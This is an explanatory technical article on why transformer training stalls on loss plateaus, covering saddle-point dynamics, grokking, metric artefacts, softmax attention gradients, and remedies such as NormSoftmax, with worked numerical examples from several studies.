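# Why transformers stall before they learn: loss plateaus, induction heads, simplicity bias and gradient starvation

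## What a loss plateau is

A loss plateau is a stretch of neural-network training in which the error barely falls even though the network could reach a much lower error. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. On some tasks, a transformer's error barely changes for thousands of training steps and then drops sharply in a fraction of that time.

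Researchers have proposed several causes of loss plateaus. Some involve attention, the part of a transformer that moves information around a sequence. Others, such as simplicity bias and gradient starvation, are older and more general. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to learn simpler rules first, or to rely on them alone. Gradient starvation occurs when one feature loses its training signal because another feature already predicts the same examples. These explanations all concern the loss, its gradient, and the weights that attention assigns.

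### Loss, gradient and attention

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A classifier does the same with labels. Cross-entropy loss scores such a prediction by the probability p that went to the correct answer:

L = −ln p

The training loss is the average of this number over many examples. An example's loss is 0 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, 0.693 if it gives it one half, and 2.303 if it gives it one tenth. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

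Training adjusts the network's weights θ by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and every step moves the weights a little way downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy, and many experiments use optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each weight. Even so, the weights hardly move where the slopes are tiny, however far the network is from a good solution.

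Inside a transformer, each position in the sequence carries a vector called the residual stream. Layers add their output to this vector instead of replacing it. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while the feed-forward layers between them work on a single position at a time. An attention head multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what a position is looking for, the key for what a position offers to others, and the value for the content it passes on. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is the attention score for that pair. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024),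 in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, write the whole operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/τ)V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions. The temperature τ controls how sharply the head concentrates. Take two positions with scores 2 and 0. At τ = 1 they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12; at τ = 4 the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, and at τ = 0.25 the first position takes more than 0.999. The usual choice is τ = √d_k, where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors, because that is the typical size of a dot product between random vectors of that length. Temperature also affects how fast the scores can change in training, by way of the derivative of softmax.

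### Reading the height of a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on a small arithmetic task. Given a list of 16 numbers, the model must output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. It soon learned to copy the first number but kept getting the sums wrong, and the loss stayed high. Then the loss dropped suddenly to its optimum. Copying the first number is a partial solution, a rule that handles the easier part of a task. The loss under this rule sets the height of the plateau.

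The height of a plateau usually indicates which partial solution the model has learned. With ten equally likely labels, blind guessing gives a loss of ln 10 = 2.303. A model that has narrowed the ten to two, and splits its probability evenly between them, has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. If training stays at 0.693 for a long time, a reasonable guess is that the model has learned to rule out eight labels but not to distinguish the last two. Checking this requires looking at individual predictions, because a model that solves 70% of the examples perfectly and guesses blindly on the rest has almost the same average loss.

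Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, built a task where both checks are possible. Each six-character string is paired with K different targets, and a two-character selector in the input picks out the right one. A model that uses the string but ignores the selector cannot get its loss below ln K. For values of K from 3 to 36, the loss fell within a few hundred steps to a plateau at 1.01 ± 0.02 times ln K. Shuffling the selectors between examples did not change the loss during the plateau, which is direct evidence that the model was not yet using them.

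*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a task on which the loss paused near half a bit before falling again. The network had to compute two parities (whether the count of ones among certain input bits is odd) and combine them with NAND, an operation that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. A network that had learned only one parity would have a loss of about half a bit. On the half of the inputs where that parity is 0, the answer is always 1, so the network can predict it with no loss. On the other half, the answer depends on the parity it has not learned, so it can only guess with even odds, which gives a loss of one bit and an average of half a bit across all inputs.

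### Why descent is slow near a saddle point

The height of a plateau shows what a model has learned so far. Why training lingers there is a separate matter, and a common answer is that the weights are close to a saddle point, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. The simplest example is

f(x, y) = x² − y²

Both slopes are zero at the origin, but moving along x raises the function and moving along y lowers it. The gradient is (2x, −2y), so each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 + 2η.

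Let η be 0.01 and start at x = 1 and y = 0.000001. In the first 150 steps, x shrinks and f falls from 1 to about 0.002. Over the next 430 steps, f changes by little more than 0.01. It then falls to −1 in fewer than 120 steps. Throughout, y grows by 2% at every step, but for most of that time it is too small to affect f much. The wait is roughly ln(1/y₀)/(ηc) steps, where y₀ is the starting value of y and c is the strength of the downward curvature (here 2). Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle therefore adds only about 350 steps, while making the downward curve four hundred times shallower makes the wait four hundred times longer.

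*Focus and Dilution* (2026) applies the same analysis to attention layers that start from very small weights. Near each saddle, stable directions hold the weights in place while movement along unstable directions grows until it dominates. Training may pass several saddles in a row, which is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The theory is best supported for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. The theory's link to realistic transformers is not yet fully established, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

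However, Sahasrabudhe measured the curvature of the loss in one small transformer during its plateau on the selector task with K = 20. The strongest upward curvature was about 2.8, and there was a downward curvature of about −0.005. The loss therefore curved downward in at least one direction, but about 560 times more weakly than it curved upward in the sharpest direction.

### Local minima, irreducible loss and grokking

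At a local minimum every small move raises the loss, so gradient descent without noise never leaves one. It can leave a saddle without the loss rising. The two look alike on a loss curve, but measuring curvature can tell them apart. Adding noise can too, with less certainty, because it should help training escape a minimum. In Sahasrabudhe's runs, a higher learning rate, which makes training noisier, lengthened the plateau from 2,100 steps to 7,550 across a roughly sevenfold range of rates. That counts against a local minimum, but it also conflicts with the toy function above, where a larger η means an earlier exit. Sahasrabudhe attributes the longer plateau to noise repeatedly pushing the weights out of line with the shallow downhill direction. This seems plausible, but most of the runs used a single random seed and a model of about 600,000 parameters.

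A loss can also stop falling because nothing is left to learn. For example, no model can predict fair coin flips with an average loss below ln 2. In general, the lowest possible average loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once the input X is known. A plateau is a stall well above that minimum. In the selector task, a stall at ln K is a plateau because a model could use the selector to reach zero loss. If the selector were removed from the input, ln K would be the lowest possible loss.

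For synthetic tasks, one can often compute the lowest achievable loss. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained models on sequences of 32 bits whose first half is random and whose second half follows from the first by a fixed rule. Because the random bits are unpredictable, the average loss cannot fall below (15/32) × ln 2, or about 0.325. Nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary text, so it is much harder to say how much further a language model's loss could fall.

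People often confuse grokking with a loss plateau, since both involve a long wait and then a sudden gain. A model that groks already has close to perfect accuracy on its training data, but its accuracy on unseen test data stays near chance, sometimes for a very long time, before jumping. The classic case is modular arithmetic learned from a limited set of examples. On a loss plateau, the model has not solved the training examples either, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that training and validation performance jump at the same time. Gopalani and Hu excluded grokking by drawing a fresh batch of examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise, and training loss and test loss were practically the same. The two phenomena may still have something in common, since in both of them useful structure can build up inside the network before performance improves.

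### Sudden gains that come from the metric

Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raised this point against "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear all at once when models pass a certain size. If an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p⁵. As p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, and with longer answers the rise looks even more abrupt.

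A good deal of evidence supports the objection. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens, the sudden jumps in performance became smooth improvements.

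Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about model size, but it applies just as well to training time. A graph of exact-match accuracy against training steps can show a plateau even while the loss is falling smoothly. Cross-entropy does not create such false plateaus, because the loss −ln p changes continuously with p and has no threshold. They assume that this loss improves smoothly, so if the loss itself stalls and then drops, a threshold in the metric cannot be the cause.

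Other continuous measures have shown sudden changes too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the correct option and a squared error. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match on addition problems with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and training runs that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters. Even with a continuous metric, a fairly gradual fall looks sudden if it happens between two widely spaced checkpoints.

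### Smooth totals and stalled skills

Plateaus are hard to study in language models because they mostly do not show up in the total loss. The total loss curve is regular enough that laboratories can predict its end point with reasonable accuracy from the size of the model and the computing budget, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

Averaging over tokens can smooth out sudden drops in the loss on individual skills. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops by 2 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. Many such drops at different times add up to a gentle slope. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity tasks that appeared with different frequencies. Each task's loss fell sharply, generally earlier for common tasks than for rare ones, but the fall in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times broader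 than the median task's.

It is less certain that real text behaves like 64 parity tasks. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and split each change in loss by the direction the weights had moved. Along single directions, the loss on groups of tokens that shared a grammatical pattern fell suddenly, while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. This supports the idea of hidden steps, but a step along one direction is a weaker finding than a plateau in the loss on a token. Many tokens may draw on several skills at once. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) compared models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Only some tokens showed one clean drop, and even those drops could have been noise.

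Baherwani and colleagues studied single skills in Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. The probability of the right digit stayed very small and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, at a different time for each random seed. The stall before the jump is less clear than the jump itself, because a rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 looks flat on a graph of probability even though the loss falls by almost 7 nats.

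One transition is large enough to see in the total loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports a single bump in the training curve when the models form induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. One-layer models don't show this bump.

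## Tasks with an unrewarded intermediate step

Hoffmann and colleagues built small tasks in which they knew every step a transformer had to learn. On real text, nobody can list those steps in advance, and a sudden drop in the loss does not show which steps the model had to learn before it. In each task, the correct label depends on an intermediate result, but the training data contain no label for that result. Transformers soon did as well as they could without the intermediate result and then stalled, often for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). Some runs then improved suddenly, while others were still stuck when training ended. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the stall to the softmax function inside attention, based on measurements of stalled networks and changes to softmax that shorten the stall.

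### Learning the label without the step before it

Call the input x, the label y and the intermediate result z. Hoffmann and colleagues write the task as

p(y|x, z) · p(z|x)

Here p(z|x) is the job of working out z from the input, and p(y|x, z) is the job of finding the label given z. The model only outputs probabilities for y, so its prediction is a sum over the possible values of z:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) · p(z|x)

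The loss, −ln p(y|x), has no term for the intermediate step z. The partial solution on these tasks is to learn p(y|x, z) but use the overall frequency p(z) in place of p(z|x), which can lower the loss a good deal.

In the main task, each image is a two-by-two grid of smaller pictures. The top-left and bottom-right pictures are handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, and the other two show clothing. The label is the type of clothing at the top right if the digits match and at the bottom left if they differ. The intermediate result z is the location of the picture that determines the label.

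A model that recognises clothing perfectly but picks the location at random gets half the images right. It also gets a tenth of the rest right, because there are ten types of clothing and the two pictures sometimes show the same one, which brings the total to 55%. Mistakes in recognising the clothing lower this figure, and Hoffmann and colleagues give a range of 40–55% for models that guess the location. They counted a run as a success once its validation accuracy passed 70%, which a model cannot reach without using the digits.

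They also checked that stalled models rely on p(z). Normally each location is correct half the time. When they made the top-right picture correct 65% of the time, the transformer first learned to always pick the top right, and its accuracy stalled at a correspondingly higher level.

A second task uses no images. The input is four numbers a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 10. The answer is c if exactly one of a and b is even, and d otherwise. Choosing between c and d at random is right 6 times in 11. A one-layer transformer with ordinary attention exceeded this accuracy in three of five runs, again with a sudden jump, so the stall does not require a deep network or difficult visual features.

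In both tasks, one digit alone is of little or no use. Knowing that the top-left digit is a 1 leaves the location exactly as uncertain as before, and knowing that a is even gives almost no help in choosing between c and d. This is the structure of exclusive or (XOR), where the answer depends on whether two things differ. It would weaken the early training signal with or without softmax, since attending to one digit brings no reward until the network also attends to the other.

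XOR does not stall every network, however. A ResNet, an image network built from convolutions instead of attention, passed the 70% mark at epoch 3 in all ten runs and ended with 99.4% accuracy. A convolution combines neighbouring parts of an image by design, so the network does not have to learn which parts to combine. But the two architectures differ in many other ways, so this comparison suggests that something about transformers causes the stall without showing that it is softmax.

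### Digits present but never compared

Hoffmann and colleagues used a vision transformer with seven layers and four heads per layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information for the final classification.

To find out what a stalled network had learned, researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given fact from the network's internal vectors. The probes could identify the digits well from every layer, even early in training. Attention filtered out some of the digit information in deeper layers, but the residual stream preserved it. The probes could not recover the target location from stalled networks, but they recovered it with high accuracy from networks that had made the jump. A more sensitive method, which measures how much data a probe needs, also found that the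 clearest difference between the two groups was in the target location.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so its success with the digits shows only that the information was available. Still, the contrast indicates that the stalled network encoded both facts needed for the task but had not combined them.

Attention maps suggest why some networks stalled. Successful networks attended to the digits in early layers and mostly to the correct clothing picture in later ones, while stalled networks attended to the clothing and hardly at all to the digits. Because only attention moves information between positions, a network that does not attend to the digits cannot compare them.

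The gradients were consistent with this. In the first layer, the gradients for the query and key weights were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those for the value weights, and most of the key gradient came from the clothing patches. Training was therefore mainly improving the network's recognition of clothing and doing little to redirect its attention.

The finding about the gradient's source seems more important than the one about its size. The image runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If every gradient in a matrix is ten times smaller, the matrix still changes at nearly the same speed. But if the clothing supplies most of the gradient for a shared weight, Adam cannot enlarge the digits' share separately.

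### The derivative of softmax

Small query and key gradients follow partly from the derivative of softmax. Let s_j be the score of position j after division by the temperature. Its attention weight is

A_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

Now raise the score of position k slightly. If k is the same position as j, the numerator and the denominator both grow, and the quotient rule gives A_j − A_j², or A_j(1 − A_j). If k is a different position, only the denominator grows, and the result is −A_jA_k. One formula covers both cases:

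∂A_j/∂s_k = A_j(δ_jk − A_k)

where δ_jk is 1 if j and k are the same position and 0 otherwise.

The derivative of a position's attention weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), so very small and very large weights are both hard to change. The derivative reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a weight of 0.5. In a head that spreads attention evenly over 64 positions, each weight is 1/64 and the derivative is about 0.015, which is 16 times smaller than the maximum. At a weight of 0.99, the derivative is 0.0099, which is 25 times smaller.

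Putting this derivative into the head's output, o = Σ_j A_jv_j, where v_j is the value at position j, gives

∂o/∂s_k = A_k(v_k − o)

The training signal for a score is therefore proportional to the attention its position already receives times the difference between that position's value and the current average. A position with almost no attention gets almost no signal to increase it. The signal is also small when all positions carry similar values, whatever the attention weights are.

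Hoffmann and colleagues describe the stalled networks' attention before a jump as being at neither extreme and on the wrong tokens. Most of the attention weights were tiny, which suggests attention that was spread too evenly, but the clothing patches received some fairly large weights. They call this pattern local uniform attention, because the weights within the digit regions are small and nearly equal even though the head has clear preferences elsewhere in the image.

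Suppose a clothing patch has a weight of 0.2 and a digit patch has a weight of 0.002. If their values differ equally from the average and matter equally to the loss, the clothing score gets a gradient 100 times as large. In practice the gap is larger, because later layers have not yet learned to use the digits. Multiplying the whole gradient by ten does not change the ratio.

### Lower temperatures and NormSoftmax

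If attention over the digits is too even, making softmax sharper should help. Hoffmann and colleagues tried this in several ways, including lowering the softmax temperature from its default of √64 = 8. One variant fixed the temperature at 1/3. Another, which they call heat treatment, raised it from 1/3 to 8 over the first half of training, so that attention started sharp but could spread out later.

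The most effective change was NormSoftmax, which Jiang, Gu and Pan had proposed in *NormSoftmax* (2023) as a general way to speed up and stabilise training. They had noticed that the inputs to softmax change a great deal early in training. Their method divides the query-key products by their measured standard deviation σ whenever that is smaller than the usual temperature:

softmax(QKᵀ / min(σ(QKᵀ), τ))

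For example, suppose the products have a standard deviation of 0.8 early in training. A position two standard deviations above the mean has a product 1.6 higher than an average position. With a temperature of 8, it gets exp(0.2) = 1.22 times the average position's weight. With NormSoftmax, it gets exp(2) = 7.4 times as much. (For the vision transformer, Hoffmann and colleagues in fact divided by the variance, which worked better.)

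They compared these changes with two that leave softmax unchanged. One rescales the query, key and value gradients in each layer to the same norm. The other is a longer warm-up, the initial period of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. In the table, the mean epoch includes only runs that made the jump. The last column shows the number of successes on the main task over nine learning-rate schedules with four random seeds each.

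| Network | Main task: successes | Mean epoch of jump | No fixed positions: successes | Mean epoch of jump | Successes over nine schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default attention, τ = 8 | 7/10 | 207 | 0/4 | – | 4/36 |
| Warm-up of 20 epochs | 8/10 | 206 | 1/4 | 117 | 14/36 |
| Gradient rescaling | 10/10 | 119 | 0/4 | – | 5/36 |
| Rising temperature, 1/3 to 8 | 10/10 | 74 | 1/4 | 242 | 25/36 |
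| Low temperature, τ = 1/3 | 10/10 | 67 | 1/4 | 191 | 20/36 |
| NormSoftmax | 10/10 | 28 | 3/4 | 229 | 36/36 |
| ResNet | 10/10 | 3 | 4/4 | 4 | – |

The difference between 7/10 and 10/10 is weak evidence by itself. If three failures fell at random among twenty runs, all three would be in the default group about one time in ten. The timing and the results across learning rates are much more convincing. The ten-seed comparison used each method's best schedule, which favors default attention. Across all nine schedules, default attention succeeded in 4 of 36 runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in every run.

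Raising the temperature instead lowered the success rate. The transformer succeeded in six of ten runs at a temperature of about 13, and in only three of ten at 40. More weight decay, which can make grokking happen sooner, lowered the rate to five in ten. Changing the network's size had no consistent effect. A shallower network with more heads succeeded in all four runs on the main task, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that this design failed on the harder one.

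The stalls on the main task all seem to have been temporary. When Hoffmann and colleagues extended training to 3,000 epochs, all four runs with default attention left the plateau under every learning-rate schedule. The gradients were small but not zero, which fits a nearly flat region or a saddle point better than a local minimum.

### Why rescaling fails on the harder task

In the harder task, the digit and the clothing picture in each row swap places at random, so the network cannot find the digits by position. It still has to compare them, and the result now determines whether the top or the bottom clothing picture counts. Default attention failed in all four runs.

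Gradient rescaling also failed in all four, despite its ten successes on the main task. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the query and key gradients are just too small overall. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the failure to the imbalance between digits and clothing, which rescaling leaves in place. Rescaling may also have changed the actual steps less than one would expect, because AdamW already cancels most constant differences in gradient size.

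AdamW also complicates the success of lower temperatures. Since the scores are query-key products divided by τ, the derivative of an attention weight with respect to those products is

A_j(δ_jk − A_k) / τ

Lowering τ from 8 to 1/3 multiplies this by 24 even if every attention weight stays the same. With AdamW, a typical step changes the query and key weights by about the same amount as before, but the scores move 24 times as far. A lower temperature therefore makes attention both sharper and faster to learn. NormSoftmax does the same early in training, when the products vary little. The interventions show that the attention scores are a bottleneck, but not whether the main problem is that attention is too even or that the scores move too slowly.

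Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, changed the learning speed but not the temperature. They trained single-layer models with plain stochastic gradient descent, where a higher learning rate directly gives larger steps. When the query and key weights learned faster than the output and value weights, attention concentrated more on the informative tokens, although the models reached a similar loss. In this setting, if the output and value weights learn quickly, they can get the right answer from weak attention, and training then no longer pushes attention to sharpen. In one experiment with attention held fixed, the loss came close to zero when informative tokens received just 20% of the weight. But the models did not have to solve an unrewarded intermediate step, so the result does not show that faster query-key learning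 would end Hoffmann and colleagues' plateaus.

NormSoftmax succeeded in three of four runs on the harder task, but it took about 229 epochs, compared with 28 on the main task. The low temperature and the rising temperature each succeeded once. Hoffmann and colleagues had not tuned the temperatures for this task, and four runs are too few to rank the methods confidently.

Every version of the transformer they tried failed on another variant, in which the digits ranged from 1 to 4 and the network had to decide whether both belonged to the same group, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Default attention, the low temperature and NormSoftmax all scored 0/4. Changing softmax evidently does not remove every obstacle, although further tuning might have helped.

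### How much depends on the intermediate step

Hoffmann and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty of the intermediate step largely determines when the jump comes. Several of their variants support this. When the network had to compare the colours of two digits instead of their shapes, it made the jump after 92 epochs on average with default attention and after 8 with NormSoftmax. When it only had to check whether two clothing pictures were in the same column, it made the jump after just 14 epochs with default attention.

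One variant fits less well. The network again had to decide whether two digits, each a 1 or a 2, matched. It then had to name the type of clothing in the top-right picture if they did, and the picture's colour if they didn't. This is the same intermediate step as in the main task, with colours that are, if anything, more varied. Yet default attention succeeded in all four runs, after an average of 12 epochs instead of 207. The low temperature was slower here, at 21 epochs.

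In this variant, the target picture is always in the same place, so the network can always attend there and use the digits only to decide what to report about the picture. In the main task, the network has to use the result of the comparison to redirect its attention from one picture to another. That difference could explain why the plateau is much shorter in the variant. If so, comparing the digits is at most part of the difficulty. But the labels also differ between the two tasks, and Hoffmann and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

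### Photographs, Wikipedia and handwritten characters

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested for the effect on more realistic data by rebuilding the main task from photographs, with dogs in place of digits and objects from 100 categories in place of clothing. A larger vision transformer with default attention reached 41% accuracy, but its accuracy never jumped. With NormSoftmax, it jumped at epoch 131. The task still has the same artificial two-step structure.

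They trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia. Its loss levelled off and then dropped sharply, and the drop came earlier with NormSoftmax. They suspect that the model first learns how common each word is and then learns to adjust its predictions using the context. This is plausible, but nobody can measure z on Wikipedia or check that the plateau ends when the model learns it.

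The remaining test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. A GPT-2 model was given a sequence of labelled characters and had to label a final one. It could do this by memorising characters during training or by finding a matching example in the sequence, which is in-context learning. The model scored higher with NormSoftmax than without it on characters from ten classes it had not seen in training, averaged over four seeds. NormSoftmax also seemed to prevent runs in which the jump was small or missing.

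In the 2023 version of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that they had "only indications" that their analysis carries over to real data. By the 2024 version, they had added the Omniglot results and concluded that their observations do transfer. The earlier wording still seems fairer, because NormSoftmax began as a general method for faster training and could help on Wikipedia for reasons unrelated to an intermediate step.

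### Later tests of the softmax explanation

Later studies have mostly tested parts of this account on other tasks. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) reports a very similar course of training in a three-layer transformer that had to follow a chain of two facts, from a starting item through a linking item to an end item. After about 400 steps, the model could tell end items from linking items but chose among the end items at random. At around 800 steps, it suddenly learned to follow the chain. The paper does not test whether softmax is responsible for this pattern of a partial solution followed by a jump.

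The evidence on whether softmax causes plateaus is mixed. Gopalani and Hu found plateaus with linear attention, which has no softmax, so not all plateaus depend on softmax.

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) even suggests that softmax can help. The model had to find the two relevant bits in an input and compute their XOR, a task similar to the comparison in Hoffmann and colleagues' tasks. With a learning rate chosen from the theory, softmax heads quickly put almost all their attention on the right bits, and the loss converged within a few epochs in nearly all runs. Linear attention converged in only about half the runs, and much later. Heads that used the error function instead of softmax mostly stayed stuck. At a lower, more typical learning rate, softmax heads still found the bits, but gradually. XOR and softmax together are therefore not enough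 to cause a long stall. However, the model and learning rate were suited to this particular problem, and the network did not have the easier option of classifying clothing.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the softmax account. It analyses how a single attention layer learns to copy a token. With softmax, the copying pattern appears in a discontinuous jump, whereas linear attention goes through an initial transition and then changes smoothly towards the same pattern. This suggests that softmax contributes to the abruptness. However, the theory describes a probability distribution over the attention weights of trained networks, not how many steps gradient descent spends on a plateau.

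*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a related problem in language models that learn facts about individuals. Recall stayed flat for a while, even as attention to the name tokens steadily increased. The paper proposes that, until this attention develops, errors on a fact do not propagate back properly to the name it belongs to. As in the digit problem, a position that gets little attention also gets little training signal.

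*LASER* (Duvvuri and Dhillon, 2024) examined the small softmax derivative in much larger language models. In a model with 2.2 billion parameters, about 80% of attention weights were below 0.001. LASER attention averages the exponentials of the values and then takes the logarithm. For two positions, ordinary attention has a derivative of (v₁ − v₂)A(1 − A). If v₁ is much larger than v₂, LASER attention has a derivative of about 1 − A, which does not vanish when A is small.

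This brought modest but fairly consistent gains. In a 301-million-parameter model, test loss fell from 2.641 to 2.595, and in a 7.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on a set of language tasks rose from 52.5% to 54.0%. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) multiplies the output of softmax by its input to enlarge the gradients, and also reports improvements across model sizes.

Duvvuri and Dhillon repeated the comparison with LAMB, an optimiser that removes most of the effect of gradient size. Their method still had the lower test loss, 2.741 against 2.758, so larger gradients alone do not explain the gain. In the 2.2-billion-parameter model, tuning the temperature of ordinary attention raised average accuracy only from 62.3% to 62.5%, while their method reached 63.4%. By contrast, a lower temperature cut the wait by two thirds in Hoffmann and colleagues' small vision transformer. But the language-model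 comparisons measure performance at the end of training, and a change that shortened an early plateau could have almost no effect on the final score.

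## Why learning the attention pattern is slow

The plateaus that Gopalani and Hu found with linear attention mean that the small derivative of softmax cannot be the only reason that attention is slow to learn. In the same experiments, they followed the attention pattern through training on the moving-window-sum task. With five input numbers instead of sixteen, an example looks like this:

Input: 3, 9, 12, 5, 14

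Output: 3, 12, 4, 0, 2

The sums are modulo 17, so 9 + 12 = 21 becomes 4. To compute them correctly, the model must use a different pair of inputs at each output position.

### Attention improves before the loss falls

During the plateau, most of the model's outputs after the first were repeats. For the example above, it might have answered 3, 7, 7, 7, 7. After about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of outputs matched the next one. The untrained network rarely repeated outputs, so training produced the repetition.

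The hidden states at the output positions, which are the vectors the model uses to predict each token, also became nearly parallel. Leaving out the first output, their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. The vectors entering the attention layer were not parallel, but those leaving it were, and they also grew quickly in length. This suggests that attention was adding much the same large vector at every position, which made the differences between positions small by comparison.

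The repetition does not seem to come from the training data. In a related task, where each output is the running total modulo 17, neighbouring outputs in the data are never equal, yet early in training the model still used only a few different numbers. When every correct output was a copy of the first input, the loss fell with no noticeable plateau. Constant answers are apparently among the easiest things for a transformer to learn.

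To see whether the model made progress during the plateau, Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct pairs of positions. This share rose gradually over the whole run, from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely moved, but this share was already rising, and both the repetition and the collapse were decreasing.

### Scaling and fixing the attention pattern

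Correct attention rises before the loss falls, but that rise could be a side effect of some other change. To test this, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention values at the correct positions by a constant during training. When they used a factor of 10 from the first step, the loss fell sooner, and cosine similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. When they introduced the same factor at step 25, 50 or 75, the collapse eased immediately. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged the plateau, the repetition and the collapse.

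But multiplying by ten both gives the correct inputs a larger share of the layer's output and makes the gradient for those attention scores ten times larger. The experiment shows that attention controls the length of the plateau, but it doesn't show which effect matters more.

A second experiment used clamping, which means fixing part of a network's computation at its ideal value throughout training to see how the rest learns. Gopalani and Hu took the embeddings and the query and key weights from a finished run, froze them, and trained the other layers from random weights. The network learned much faster and had no real plateau. Cosine similarity rose to only about 0.45, or to 0.15 if they also froze the value and output weights of the attention layer. The plateau and the collapse remained when they instead froze a finished feed-forward layer, or only the finished embeddings and final output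 layer.

This comparison is somewhat uneven because a frozen feed-forward layer can only use vectors in the format it learned during the first run. The new attention layer has to learn that format as well as the correct positions. The result is strong evidence that attention is a bottleneck on this task, but weaker evidence that the state of the later layers makes no difference.

Gopalani and Hu also looked for repetition and collapse in language models. They gave 100 exam questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The average similarity of the hidden states rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

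The collapse does occur in language models, but these checks did not examine the attention patterns, so its link to slow attention learning is still untested there. A model that has learned only which tokens are common would also tend to repeat the most common one, and its hidden states might well be parallel for that reason.

### A stall without softmax

With softmax, the training signal for an attention score includes the factor A_k, the attention that its position already receives. Linear attention uses the scores directly as weights, so the head's output is o = Σ_j s_jv_j and

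∂o/∂s_k = v_k

Without softmax, the factor A_k is gone, so a position that receives almost no attention can still get a strong signal to increase it, but the plateau remains. Gopalani and Hu found a longer plateau when they put softmax back, so softmax may well add to a delay that has another source. If so, remedies such as NormSoftmax could still help.

Multiplication inside the attention layer is one possible source. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analyse a linear attention layer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Suppose there are q directions to learn. In each direction the query and key weights have the same size u, and the value weight is v. The layer's output depends on the product vu², so the gradient for each factor is proportional to the product of the other two. If all the weights start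 small and in the right proportion, v stays equal to u√q, and early in training

du/dt = vu/q = u²/√q

The time needed to grow from a starting value u₀ is then about √q/u₀. This wait depends much more strongly on the starting value than the wait near the simple saddle x² − y², where y grew by the same percentage at every step, however small it was. Here the percentage growth is smaller when u is smaller, so starting a thousand times smaller makes the wait a thousand times longer.

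The analysis assumes very small starting weights and plain gradient descent. Most transformers start with larger weights and train with Adam, which enlarges steps where gradients are small. These transformers still have the product structure, so it probably contributes to the delay, but it is hard to say by how much in an ordinary training run.

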